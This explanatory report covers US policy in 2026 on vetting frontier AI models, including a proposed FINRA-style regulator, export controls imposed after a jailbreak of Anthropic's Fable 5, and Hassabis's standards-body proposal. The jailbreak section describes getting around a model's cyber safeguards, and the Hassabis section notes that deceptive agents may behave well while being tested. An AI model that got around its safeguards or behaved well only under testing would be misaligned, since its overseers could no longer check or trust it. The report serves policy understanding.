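# The Trump administration's plan for a FINRA-like regulator to vet frontier AI models

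## US oversight of frontier AI before July 2026, and what FINRA is

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a plan for an independent, industry-backed regulator to vet the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. It was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. The plan did not go through. A draft executive order stalled in August, and on September 29 President Trump and the leaders of AI companies signed a voluntary accord instead.

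### What FINRA is

FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private industry body that writes rules for its members, checks that they comply and punishes those that do not. Its members are brokers and dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. A government agency supervises each SRO, approving its rules and hearing appeals from its decisions. The SEC supervises FINRA.

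FINRA's legal basis is section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress added on June 25, 1938 (U.S. Code, *Registered securities associations*, 1994). It lets an association of brokers and dealers register with the SEC. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) was one such association. The New York Stock Exchange regulated its own member firms through a subsidiary, so the industry had two private regulators. On July 26, 2007, the SEC approved merging their regulation of member firms (SEC, 2007), and four days later the combined body opened as FINRA (FINRA, *NASD and NYSE Member Regulation Combine*, 2007). It oversaw every securities firm that did business with the public. Its tasks included training, testing and licensing the people who worked in those firms, as well as arbitration and mediation (Journal of Accountancy, *Securities*, 2007).

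Bloomberg reported that the SEC "essentially farms out oversight to Finra". That is a fair description of the practice, but the arrangement is based in statute, and the SEC may register only an association that meets the conditions in Section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act. The association must be able to enforce the securities laws and its own rules against its members. It must admit any registered broker or dealer without a disqualifying record, so that established firms cannot use it to lock out a rival. Members must have fair representation in choosing the directors, and at least one director must represent investors and the companies that issue securities. The association's rules must aim to prevent fraud and protect the public, may not fix prices, and may not burden competition more than the Act's purposes require.

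Members pay for all this through dues and fees, which the association must allocate equitably. Another part of the Exchange Act, which CustomsMobile reproduces, bars a broker or dealer from most securities trading "unless such broker or dealer is a member" of a registered association. Much of FINRA's power comes from this rule, because expulsion can put a firm out of business.

### How a FINRA rule is made, enforced and appealed

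According to FINRA, the idea for a rule can come from member firms, investors, its staff or the SEC. The staff research the idea, estimate its economic effects and take it to advisory committees, including one for small firms and one for large firms. FINRA's board then decides whether to file the proposal with the SEC or ask for public comment first, which usually takes one to two months. Once the proposal is filed, the SEC publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and usually takes comments for 21 days. SEC staff can ask for amendments, and if a change is substantial, the proposal goes back to FINRA's board.

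Section 19 of the Exchange Act (*Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*) limits the SEC's discretion by requiring it to approve a proposed rule that it finds consistent with the Act and to reject any other. The SEC has 45 days from publication to approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings, and it can extend that deadline by another 45 days. Formal proceedings can extend the total to 240 days. If the SEC misses a deadline, the law treats the rule as approved.

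Some changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, including new fees, interpretations of existing rules and matters of internal administration. The SEC then has 60 days in which it can suspend the change. A similar process exists for rules that FINRA designates as "non-controversial". FINRA used it in June 2025 for a rule about putting certain expulsions on hold, according to a notice from the SEC (2025). The SEC can also add to, delete from or strike down FINRA's rules on its own initiative, after public notice and a chance for comment.

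FINRA can impose censures, fines, limits on a firm's business, suspensions and expulsions, and it can bar individuals from working for any member. It must notify the SEC of every final sanction. The firm or person sanctioned then has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review, but the sanction stays in force meanwhile unless the SEC orders otherwise. The SEC must set the sanction aside unless it finds that the conduct took place, that it broke the rules FINRA cited, and that FINRA applied those rules consistently with the purposes of the Act. The SEC can also reduce a penalty it finds excessive or oppressive.

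After a hearing, the SEC may also censure FINRA itself, restrict its activities, suspend its registration for up to twelve months, or revoke it. It may remove a director or officer who has willfully broken the rules or abused their position. People disagree about how well this system has protected investors, but brokers can at least find out in advance what the rules are, who applies them and where to appeal.

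In the spring of 2026, no federal statute required a company building advanced AI to join any organization, and none set tests that a model had to pass before release.

### Mythos and the order of June 2

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time, and the companies that build such models are called frontier developers. Trump returned to office in January 2025 hostile to regulating them, and within hours he repealed many of President Biden's AI guardrails. Biden's US AI Safety Institute survived but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is a unit of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, often before their release. By early May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and signed new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman,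 2026).

CAISI was small and had no power to stop a model's release. Its access to models depended on developers' cooperation. In January, Congress set aside at most $10 million specifically to expand it. In April, the administration dismissed its new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after a few days in the job and replaced him with Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term.

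The administration's attitude changed in April, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, unveiled Mythos. This model could find unknown software vulnerabilities, some in code that human experts had studied for decades, and chain them into working attacks without help. Anthropic kept it from the public. It first gave access to 12 American technology and financial firms, so that they could repair their systems before attackers caught up, and later added about 40 software companies (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting about the danger. Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, came to lead the government's response to the model because of the fear of an attack on the financial system.

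For a while, officials discussed strict oversight. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said in early May that future models should reach the public once "they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Trump was less keen. He was due to sign an executive order in the Oval Office on May 21 in front of technology executives, but he called off the event because he disliked the text. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

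Trump signed an order on June 2, without a ceremony. It is unclear how much it differed from the May text. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* described the earlier version as stricter, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called the two nearly identical. The time allowed for government review did fall, from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30. An Axios source attributed the shorter period to David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser and still had influence with him. According to the same account, Sacks also kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

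The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a classified testing process and a voluntary framework for government access. The process would measure how good AI models are at cyber operations and include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified. Under the framework, a developer could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. Press accounts usually described this period as the month before public release, which is later than the order specifies. Only cyber ability counts towards the threshold, so a model would not qualify for being dangerous in another way, for example in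 biology.

A final clause stated that nothing in the section authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, liked that it was voluntary but worried about the discretion it gave to the NSA director, which he thought the government could "weaponize" against a company it was quarreling with. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order set no penalty for staying out, but that a company that did so might be less likely to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Within days of the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

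The 60 days ran until August 1. The administration intervened against two companies in June, before the agencies had settled either the threshold or the framework.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. Fable used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which remained open only to trusted partners. Safeguards were supposed to stop Fable's users from using the model's hacking skills. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call about another matter with White House officials, who referred him to Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's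 Fable* (2026).

At about 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs export controls. It required the company to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. The rule applied inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, because officials use a "deemed export" standard, which treats giving a foreigner access as equivalent to shipping the product overseas. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everybody.

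Ten days earlier the president had disclaimed any licensing of AI models, but the disclaimer covered only what the June 2 order authorized, and Lutnick was relying on export law. It is doubtful that export law extends that far. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not written those powers for AI systems that people use over the internet.

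Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the directive as disproportionate and to the process behind it. The company said the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities found this way were minor, already known, and discoverable with other public models. It argued that no known safeguard stops every jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Lutnick's letter contained no details of the threat. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

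Officials gave a different account. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he declined. In Sacks's view, Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon but was now putting its consumer product ahead of safety. "Our hands were tied," a White House official said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that a prompt fix or a pause would have avoided the whole affair. Officials said they acted only against Anthropic because no other model had passed the level that Mythos set.

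Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later reran the Amazon findings on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic was testing its own case, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom it had shown the Amazon report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion to the findings. The officials' point about attitude is harder to dismiss. Within about two weeks Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though with more false alarms during ordinary coding, so some fix was possible. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to offer one before the deadline. One official described hours of talks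 early that Friday, while a source close to the company said that no warning had come before the ultimatum.

The jailbreak was probably only part of the reason. Relations had been bad since the winter, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" without exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic and the administration then quarreled over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

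Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not meet its commitments, DW reported.

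### The requests to OpenAI

In late June, the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source in the article attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and denied that the administration was taking a heavier hand in general.

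OpenAI cooperated, and on June 26 it opened a preview of GPT-5.6, whose most capable version is called Sol, only to selected organizations. How they were chosen was unclear even to OpenAI. Its executives told WIRED that they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but that they could not share details of how the White House made its decisions (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released Sol to the public on July 9.

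Bloomberg later reported that OpenAI had "made significant changes at the government's request" before releasing Sol, and that both companies considered the government's moves excessive relative to the safety problems officials had identified. The changes on record concern who could use the model and when. OpenAI also strengthened Sol's safeguards, but presented that as its own work. Its public objection was milder than Anthropic's. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the limited preview a short-term step and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. OpenAI wanted a repeatable process for future models.

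The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies decide the timing and scope of their releases and that any testing was voluntary. This matches the June 2 order but fits poorly with what other officials had said. In June, one told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Before the preview began, Lutnick had wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. A person familiar with the Anthropic case called the result "a de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now risk defying the White House. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "things feel very ad hoc."

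## The Treasury plan: the July reports and the August draft order

Bloomberg first reported the Treasury plan on Friday, July 17, eight days after OpenAI released Sol to the public. Its report, which Claims Journal carried, relied on sources who would not be named because the plan was not public. They said that the regulator Bessent had helped to design would report to the SEC, much as FINRA does. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the proposal, and one source said that Trump had not yet seen it. It was still under deliberation, and the sources warned that it could change.

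Nobody in the government confirmed this on the record. A White House official told Bloomberg only that the administration was considering "multiple proposals" to cement the US lead in AI and strengthen cybersecurity, and the Treasury did not immediately comment. Other outlets soon ran the story, but PYMNTS, in *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026), and Fortune (2026) were repeating Bloomberg's account, not confirming it independently. Better evidence came in late August, when The Information found two people who had read a draft executive order.

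Wiles's involvement suggests that the plan had become more than a Treasury idea. According to Bloomberg, she usually joined a policy debate only when it carried political risk for the president and needed coordination across many agencies. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, published after she had left her post, called her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler". She had also been an ally of Bessent's on AI before. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits the two of them and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, with reviving the June 2 order after Trump called off the May signing. Bloomberg reported that she was reviewing the Treasury plan but did not say that she supported it.

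On Tuesday of the same week, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published an essay calling for a FINRA-style body. Bloomberg wrote that the plan broadly aligned with his suggestions but did not report where Bessent got the idea. Three days is very little time to turn an essay into a Treasury proposal and send it to the chief of staff, and the idea was older than the essay. An article in Lawfare had proposed a federally supervised body of this kind in April, and Google had adopted the structure in a policy framework in June.

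### What the plan left open

Bloomberg reported that it was unclear what kinds of tests the plan would require, who would pay for the new body, and what role the SEC would have in overseeing AI companies. Hassabis wanted tests for biological as well as cyber threats, and he wanted the industry to pay, but Bloomberg's sources did not attribute these positions to Bessent.

The reports also left unclear how private the body would be. Bloomberg called it an "independent regulatory agency" and in the same sentence compared it to FINRA, which is not a government agency. The difference affects who appoints and pays the staff and what law binds them.

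The SEC's role is the hardest to explain. Bloomberg pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held, although each was considering going public within a year. That would have subjected them to the SEC's disclosure rules, but those rules govern what a company tells its investors and do not let the SEC decide whether a product is safe to release. Google's parent company and Meta had been listed for years without the SEC testing their models.

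Fortune offered a reason for choosing the SEC, calling it the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. That is an overstatement, since the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for the futures industry, the National Futures Association. The SEC does have long experience reviewing a private regulator's rules and hearing appeals against its penalties. But it registered FINRA under a section of the Exchange Act that covers associations of brokers and dealers, and a company that trains AI models is neither.

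Bloomberg did not report whether developers would have to join, or whether the body could stop a release. It described the plan as closer to the "lighter-touch, voluntary review system" of the June 2 order than to the export controls that followed. If membership was to be voluntary, the comparison with FINRA is weaker than it looks, because a developer could leave the body and keep selling its models, whereas a broker expelled by FINRA can lose its business.

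### What banks and AI companies wanted

Bloomberg's sources said the plan was meant to appease Wall Street firms that wanted to reduce the cybersecurity risks of AI and Silicon Valley companies frustrated by the administration's inconsistency. It would give both industries a larger role in setting safety standards together.

The banks' concern went back to Mythos and the urgent meeting that Bessent and Powell had called in April. In late May, *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent had privately expressed alarm at the pace of AI policy and had complained that a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. WIRED's source said that he also hoped to explore a shared framework for advanced AI with China, and that those talks had to wait until the administration had settled its policy at home.

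The developers mostly wanted to know the rules in advance, after the government had improvised them in June. They did not oppose oversight itself. Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had all published proposals for outside testing of frontier models within about five weeks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

Banks and developers could agree on predictable rules more easily than on strict ones. A bank with old software to repair benefits from each extra week that a dangerous model stays off the market, but the delay hurts the developer. Having banks and developers share the standard-setting would also have departed from FINRA's pattern, in which securities firms help write rules for their own industry, because the banks would have helped write rules for AI developers. The banks might have been a useful check on developers inclined to set lenient rules for themselves,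 but they would have had little reason to spend time on dangers that do not threaten banks, such as a model's usefulness to someone making a biological weapon.

The plan alone probably could not have given developers the certainty they wanted. Lutnick had reserved the right to restore the export controls on Anthropic, and Bloomberg reported no proposal to limit that power. Unless the Commerce Department and the White House agreed to leave release decisions to the new body, a company could have passed all of the body's tests and still received another letter.

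When the story appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot had just unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivaled more expensive American ones, and AI-related stocks had fallen. Bloomberg reported that officials sped up their work after the release to give the industry clarity. It dated the unveiling to that same Friday, so Kimi K3 cannot have prompted the plan, which had already reached Wiles.

### Opposition to a new regulator

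The administration had been divided over AI since the spring. According to Tech Policy Press's account of the canceled May order, Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross saw Mythos as a national security emergency, while David Sacks and his allies in venture capital saw it as a competitive asset that needed protection from government regulation. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), citing Politico, described three camps in the West Wing, one of which wanted light regulation so that American companies could compete with China.

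Sacks was the most persistent opponent of government review. By mid-June he was withdrawing from day-to-day work on AI, and Sriram Krishnan, the other main architect of the administration's AI agenda, was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). But Sacks could influence policy from outside the White House. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI all spoke to Trump in the hours before the president dropped the May order. Politico's sources attributed the decision to Sacks's call.

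He worried that voluntary review would become mandatory. According to Tech Policy Press, he raised this with a senior White House official even after the drafters had rewritten the May order to forbid mandatory licensing. A FINRA-like body gave him more reason to worry than that order had. Hassabis proposed starting with voluntary reviews that could later become a condition of selling in the American market, and a permanent organization with its own staff and budget would be easier to make compulsory than an arrangement among agencies.

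In Bloomberg's July 17 article, Sacks called Kimi K3 "concerning" and blamed its success on America "tying itself in knots", in part by pushing for government approval of AI models. The article did not quote him on the Treasury plan. His explanation of Kimi K3's success is weak, because the government had held back Anthropic's models for less than three weeks and Sol for about two, while Moonshot must have been building Kimi K3 for much longer. His argument is stronger as a warning, because a regulator that routinely delayed American releases could reduce the country's lead.

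Sacks opposed a new regulatory body outright at a G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina on September 1 and 2. "There's already, I think, a thicket of laws that apply to AI," he told ministers by video, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). Many general laws do apply to AI companies, but no federal law provided for vetting models for safety, as the new body was intended to do.

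Officials who accepted some regulation did not necessarily want a large federal regulator. According to Tech Policy Press, Wiles tamped down Kevin Hassett's FDA comparison inside the administration. By July, Axios was reporting that the administration publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" while its officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. This probably explains much of FINRA's appeal, since an industry body under federal supervision would let the administration say that somebody was checking the models without creating another FDA.

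Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported in mid-September that people saw Bessent and Wiles as open to regulation, while Howard Lutnick wanted Washington to stay out of the way. This description of Lutnick is odd, because he signed the export-control letter to Anthropic. One possible explanation is that his department already contained both CAISI and the bureau that runs export controls, and a new body reporting to the SEC would have competed with it. Axios reported in September that the Commerce Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy were competing for influence over AI policy, which a White House spokesperson dismissed as "fake news". Axios did not connect that rivalry to the FINRA-like body.

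### The draft order stalls

On August 27, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that a draft order had circulated inside the administration "in recent weeks". The draft called for a self-regulatory organization for companies that produce state-of-the-art models. The next day, Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, relayed the news that the order had stalled and described the proposed body as a public-private organization that would supervise the release of AI models.

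Someone had put the idea into a draft order, which The Information's two sources had viewed. The draft settled part of the ambiguity in Bloomberg's account by specifying a self-regulatory organization rather than an ordinary agency. But a draft order is still far from a policy, as the fate of the May order had shown.

At least one commentator wrote in September that the body would report to a Treasury official instead of the SEC. That would have moved the regulator from a commission used to supervising private regulators to the department whose secretary had helped design it. It is unclear whether the administration made this change. Bloomberg had named the SEC as the supervisor in July, and Axios still called the body "FINRA-like" on September 2 and mentioned no new supervisor.

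The draft was separate from the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered on June 2. That framework needed no new organization. It was ready by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A month later, the White House had still not published it.

It is unclear why the draft stalled. Sacks's opposition is the most obvious explanation, given his part in the May cancellation and his speech to the G20, but Axios, which reported that opposition, did not say he had blocked the order. The completed framework may also have made a second scheme seem less urgent. Trump's own views cannot have helped. On September 14 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

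In early September, Axios listed the FINRA-like body among the questions that the administration was still debating. But before the G20 meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press other members "not to set up new regulatory organizations to oversee AI development."

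## Demis Hassabis's proposal for a frontier AI standards body

On July 14, 2026, three days before Bloomberg reported on the Treasury plan, Demis Hassabis published an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, urging the United States to create a "Standards Body" for frontier models along the lines of FINRA. Hassabis was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, and had shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structures of proteins with AI. About half of the essay concerns the new body, and the rest discusses the benefits and dangers he expects from AI.

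### Why he wanted it

Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, was "probably only a few short years away". Companies and countries were racing to build it, and their models were improving faster than anyone's understanding of them. He was confident that researchers could solve the technical problems with enough time, but he thought the race left them too little.

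In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis added more immediate reasons. He called existing cyber risks "warning shots". He said that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have the same cyber capabilities, along with far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. He also described the June crackdown on Anthropic's models as "a bit of a wake-up call".

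One can doubt the forecast about AGI and still accept most of the proposal, because Mythos's hacking skills were already reason enough to test models before release. The forecast matters more to the case for moving as fast as Hassabis wanted and for giving the body power to slow development.

### Which models, and when

The body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". This would apply to models from any country, whether or not outsiders could download them. All other models, including those of startups and universities, would be exempt. Hassabis expected the label to carry prestige. He also wanted Frontier Labs to publish technical descriptions of their models, keep their systems secure, vet key staff and pay for safety research.

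Hassabis did not name the benchmarks or the thresholds, but he wanted the body to keep updating both as AI improved. If the thresholds rise with the best models, a model as capable as Mythos could no longer be covered in a year or two, even though it would still be just as good at breaking into computers. Hassabis did not say that any thresholds should stay fixed, but he would presumably want some to, because he was worried about this kind of ability spreading to open-source models.

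At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release, the same maximum the June 2 order had set for the government's access to models. Under Hassabis's wording, a company could share a model a week before launch and still be taking part. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gave the period as "at least 30 days", which would be a much stronger commitment.

Once the body's assessment had proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass it before releasing a frontier model in the American market. Hassabis wrote that this step "could quickly follow". He did not explain who would decide that the tests were good enough, what result would count as a pass, or what law would keep a failing model off the market. These omissions are serious because the requirement would turn a testing service into a regulator. A company that expected to fail could argue that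 the tests were not yet robust, and without criteria agreed in advance, this would be hard to disprove.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made a similar criticism. According to Kahn, Bengio understood the practical case for making the system voluntary at first but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to making it mandatory. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards.

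### The tests and the people who would run them

Hassabis wanted the body to test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and "other high-risk domains". For agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, he suggested tests for deception or attempts to get around safeguards. These are harder to design because they have to measure what a model is inclined to do, not just what it can do, and a deceptive model might behave well while being tested. That may be why he wanted models to reason in text that people can read. His list also included digital watermarks for AI-generated images, which have little to do with the other dangers.

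The body would write the test procedures. It would run national security tests with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, government research centers, some of which design America's nuclear weapons. Sharing this work makes sense because much of what an examiner needs to know about weapons is classified.

Hassabis suggested replacing outdated tests about every three months. A benchmark stops being useful once most good models get nearly everything right. A developer can also train a model on the questions, deliberately or not, so that its score overstates its ability. Held-out tests, which the examiners keep secret from developers, guard against this. Hassabis did not expect the new body to be able to write such tests at the start. It would first develop its evaluations in consultation with the companies whose models it examined, and later build the skill to work without them.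 It would also encourage outside auditors to help.

Most of the money would probably come from the industry, because the body would need expensive specialists and a lot of computing power. In the essay, Hassabis wrote only that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. He raised the idea of an independent majority in his interview with Axios, where he envisioned a board with winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and members from industry, government and the open-source community. He did not explain in either the essay or the interview who would appoint the board members.

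### The power to coordinate a slowdown

If the dangers became serious enough, the body could go as far as "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* (2026) called this the most striking part of the plan, though Hassabis gave it half a sentence. FINRA has nothing comparable. It can expel a firm that breaks the rules, but it does not ask all brokers to reduce trading temporarily.

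An American body probably could not do this by itself. In January, Hassabis said of a pause that "it's no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2026). By July he wanted the United States to go first and hoped that other countries would follow. The body would have some influence abroad, because foreign companies would have to pass its tests to sell their models in the United States. But this influence would cover only releases, so a Chinese company could keep training more capable models and sell them elsewhere. American developers would know this when the body asked them to slow down.

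Developers were more open to the idea than one might have expected. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on September 12. But Huamani (2026) found in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

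### The lobbying and the timetable

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to exist within "months" and ideally to be operating "before year-end". He had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other labs and European officials, and he said that what he was hearing from the administration was "very positive". Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that he would be in Washington the following week to lobby for the plan.

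Hassabis discussed parts of his plan early in the summer with Treasury Secretary Bessent and Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior technology advisers, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Bessent therefore probably knew of the proposal well before the essay appeared, but the report does not show that he based the Treasury plan on it.

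With his peers, Hassabis compared the body not only to FINRA but also to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. FINRA is a model for a body that the United States could set up quickly, while the nuclear agency is closer to the shared international standards he hoped would follow. He and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already called for a US-led coalition at the G7, the group of large advanced economies.

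In early August, Google announced that Hassabis was handing over as DeepMind's chief executive to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A Google spokesperson said he had chosen the new role and would focus more on scientific breakthroughs and shaping the future of AGI. The change probably gave him more time to campaign for the standards body, but he had less power to commit DeepMind to it because he no longer ran the lab day to day.

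### Thomas's proposal and Google's FARO

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, had proposed a similar body in April in the Lawfare article *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). He argued that a developer that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers to competitors and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. He cited Anthropic, which had recently abandoned a safety guarantee for new models because its competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI, which had cut the time it spent on tests before release. Antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree to be more careful.

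Thomas also argued that outsiders lack the technical details they need to judge a model, that AI changes faster than Congress can pass laws, and that if a model causes a catastrophe, a court cannot undo it by awarding damages.

Under his solution, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO). He suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that already included every major frontier developer except xAI, serve as the SRO. Each company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The board could update a benchmark at once, and the agency could suspend the change afterwards, much as the SEC can with some FINRA rules. If a developer released a model without completing the required safety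 tests, the SRO could suspend the model, fine the company and, in extreme cases, bar it from operating.

This argument depends mainly on compulsory membership, because no developer loses ground to a rival by being careful if all of them have to meet the same standard. Hassabis's voluntary first stage would not have that effect, since a company that waited for its test results could still lose customers to one that stayed out. His plan would solve the problem Thomas started with only once the tests became mandatory.

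Google took up the structure in June and called it a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) cited FINRA and several other precedents, including the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid under a federal regulator. It also cited the American Medical Association, an odd choice because state boards, not the association, license doctors.

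Google filled in some details that Thomas had left open. It suggested that a FARO could start by covering any model whose training took 10^26 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A measure of dangerous ability would soon replace this threshold. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast that smaller models were becoming more capable, so the amount of computation was a poor guide to risk (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Google suggested the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as possible supervisors. It also hoped that other governments would recognize a FARO's approval, so that a model verified in the United States would not need a second review abroad.

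The near-term demands on developers were light, however. Each company would publish its own safety framework, and an independent auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the company would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. The auditors would work from standard sets of documents, companies could propose corrections before the auditors finalized a report, and the reports would stay confidential. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described the audits as voluntary. Such an audit can show whether a company kept its commitments, but not whether those commitments were adequate or whether a particular model is dangerous. Google left audits against common technical standards for later and wanted government agencies to keep testing models themselves.

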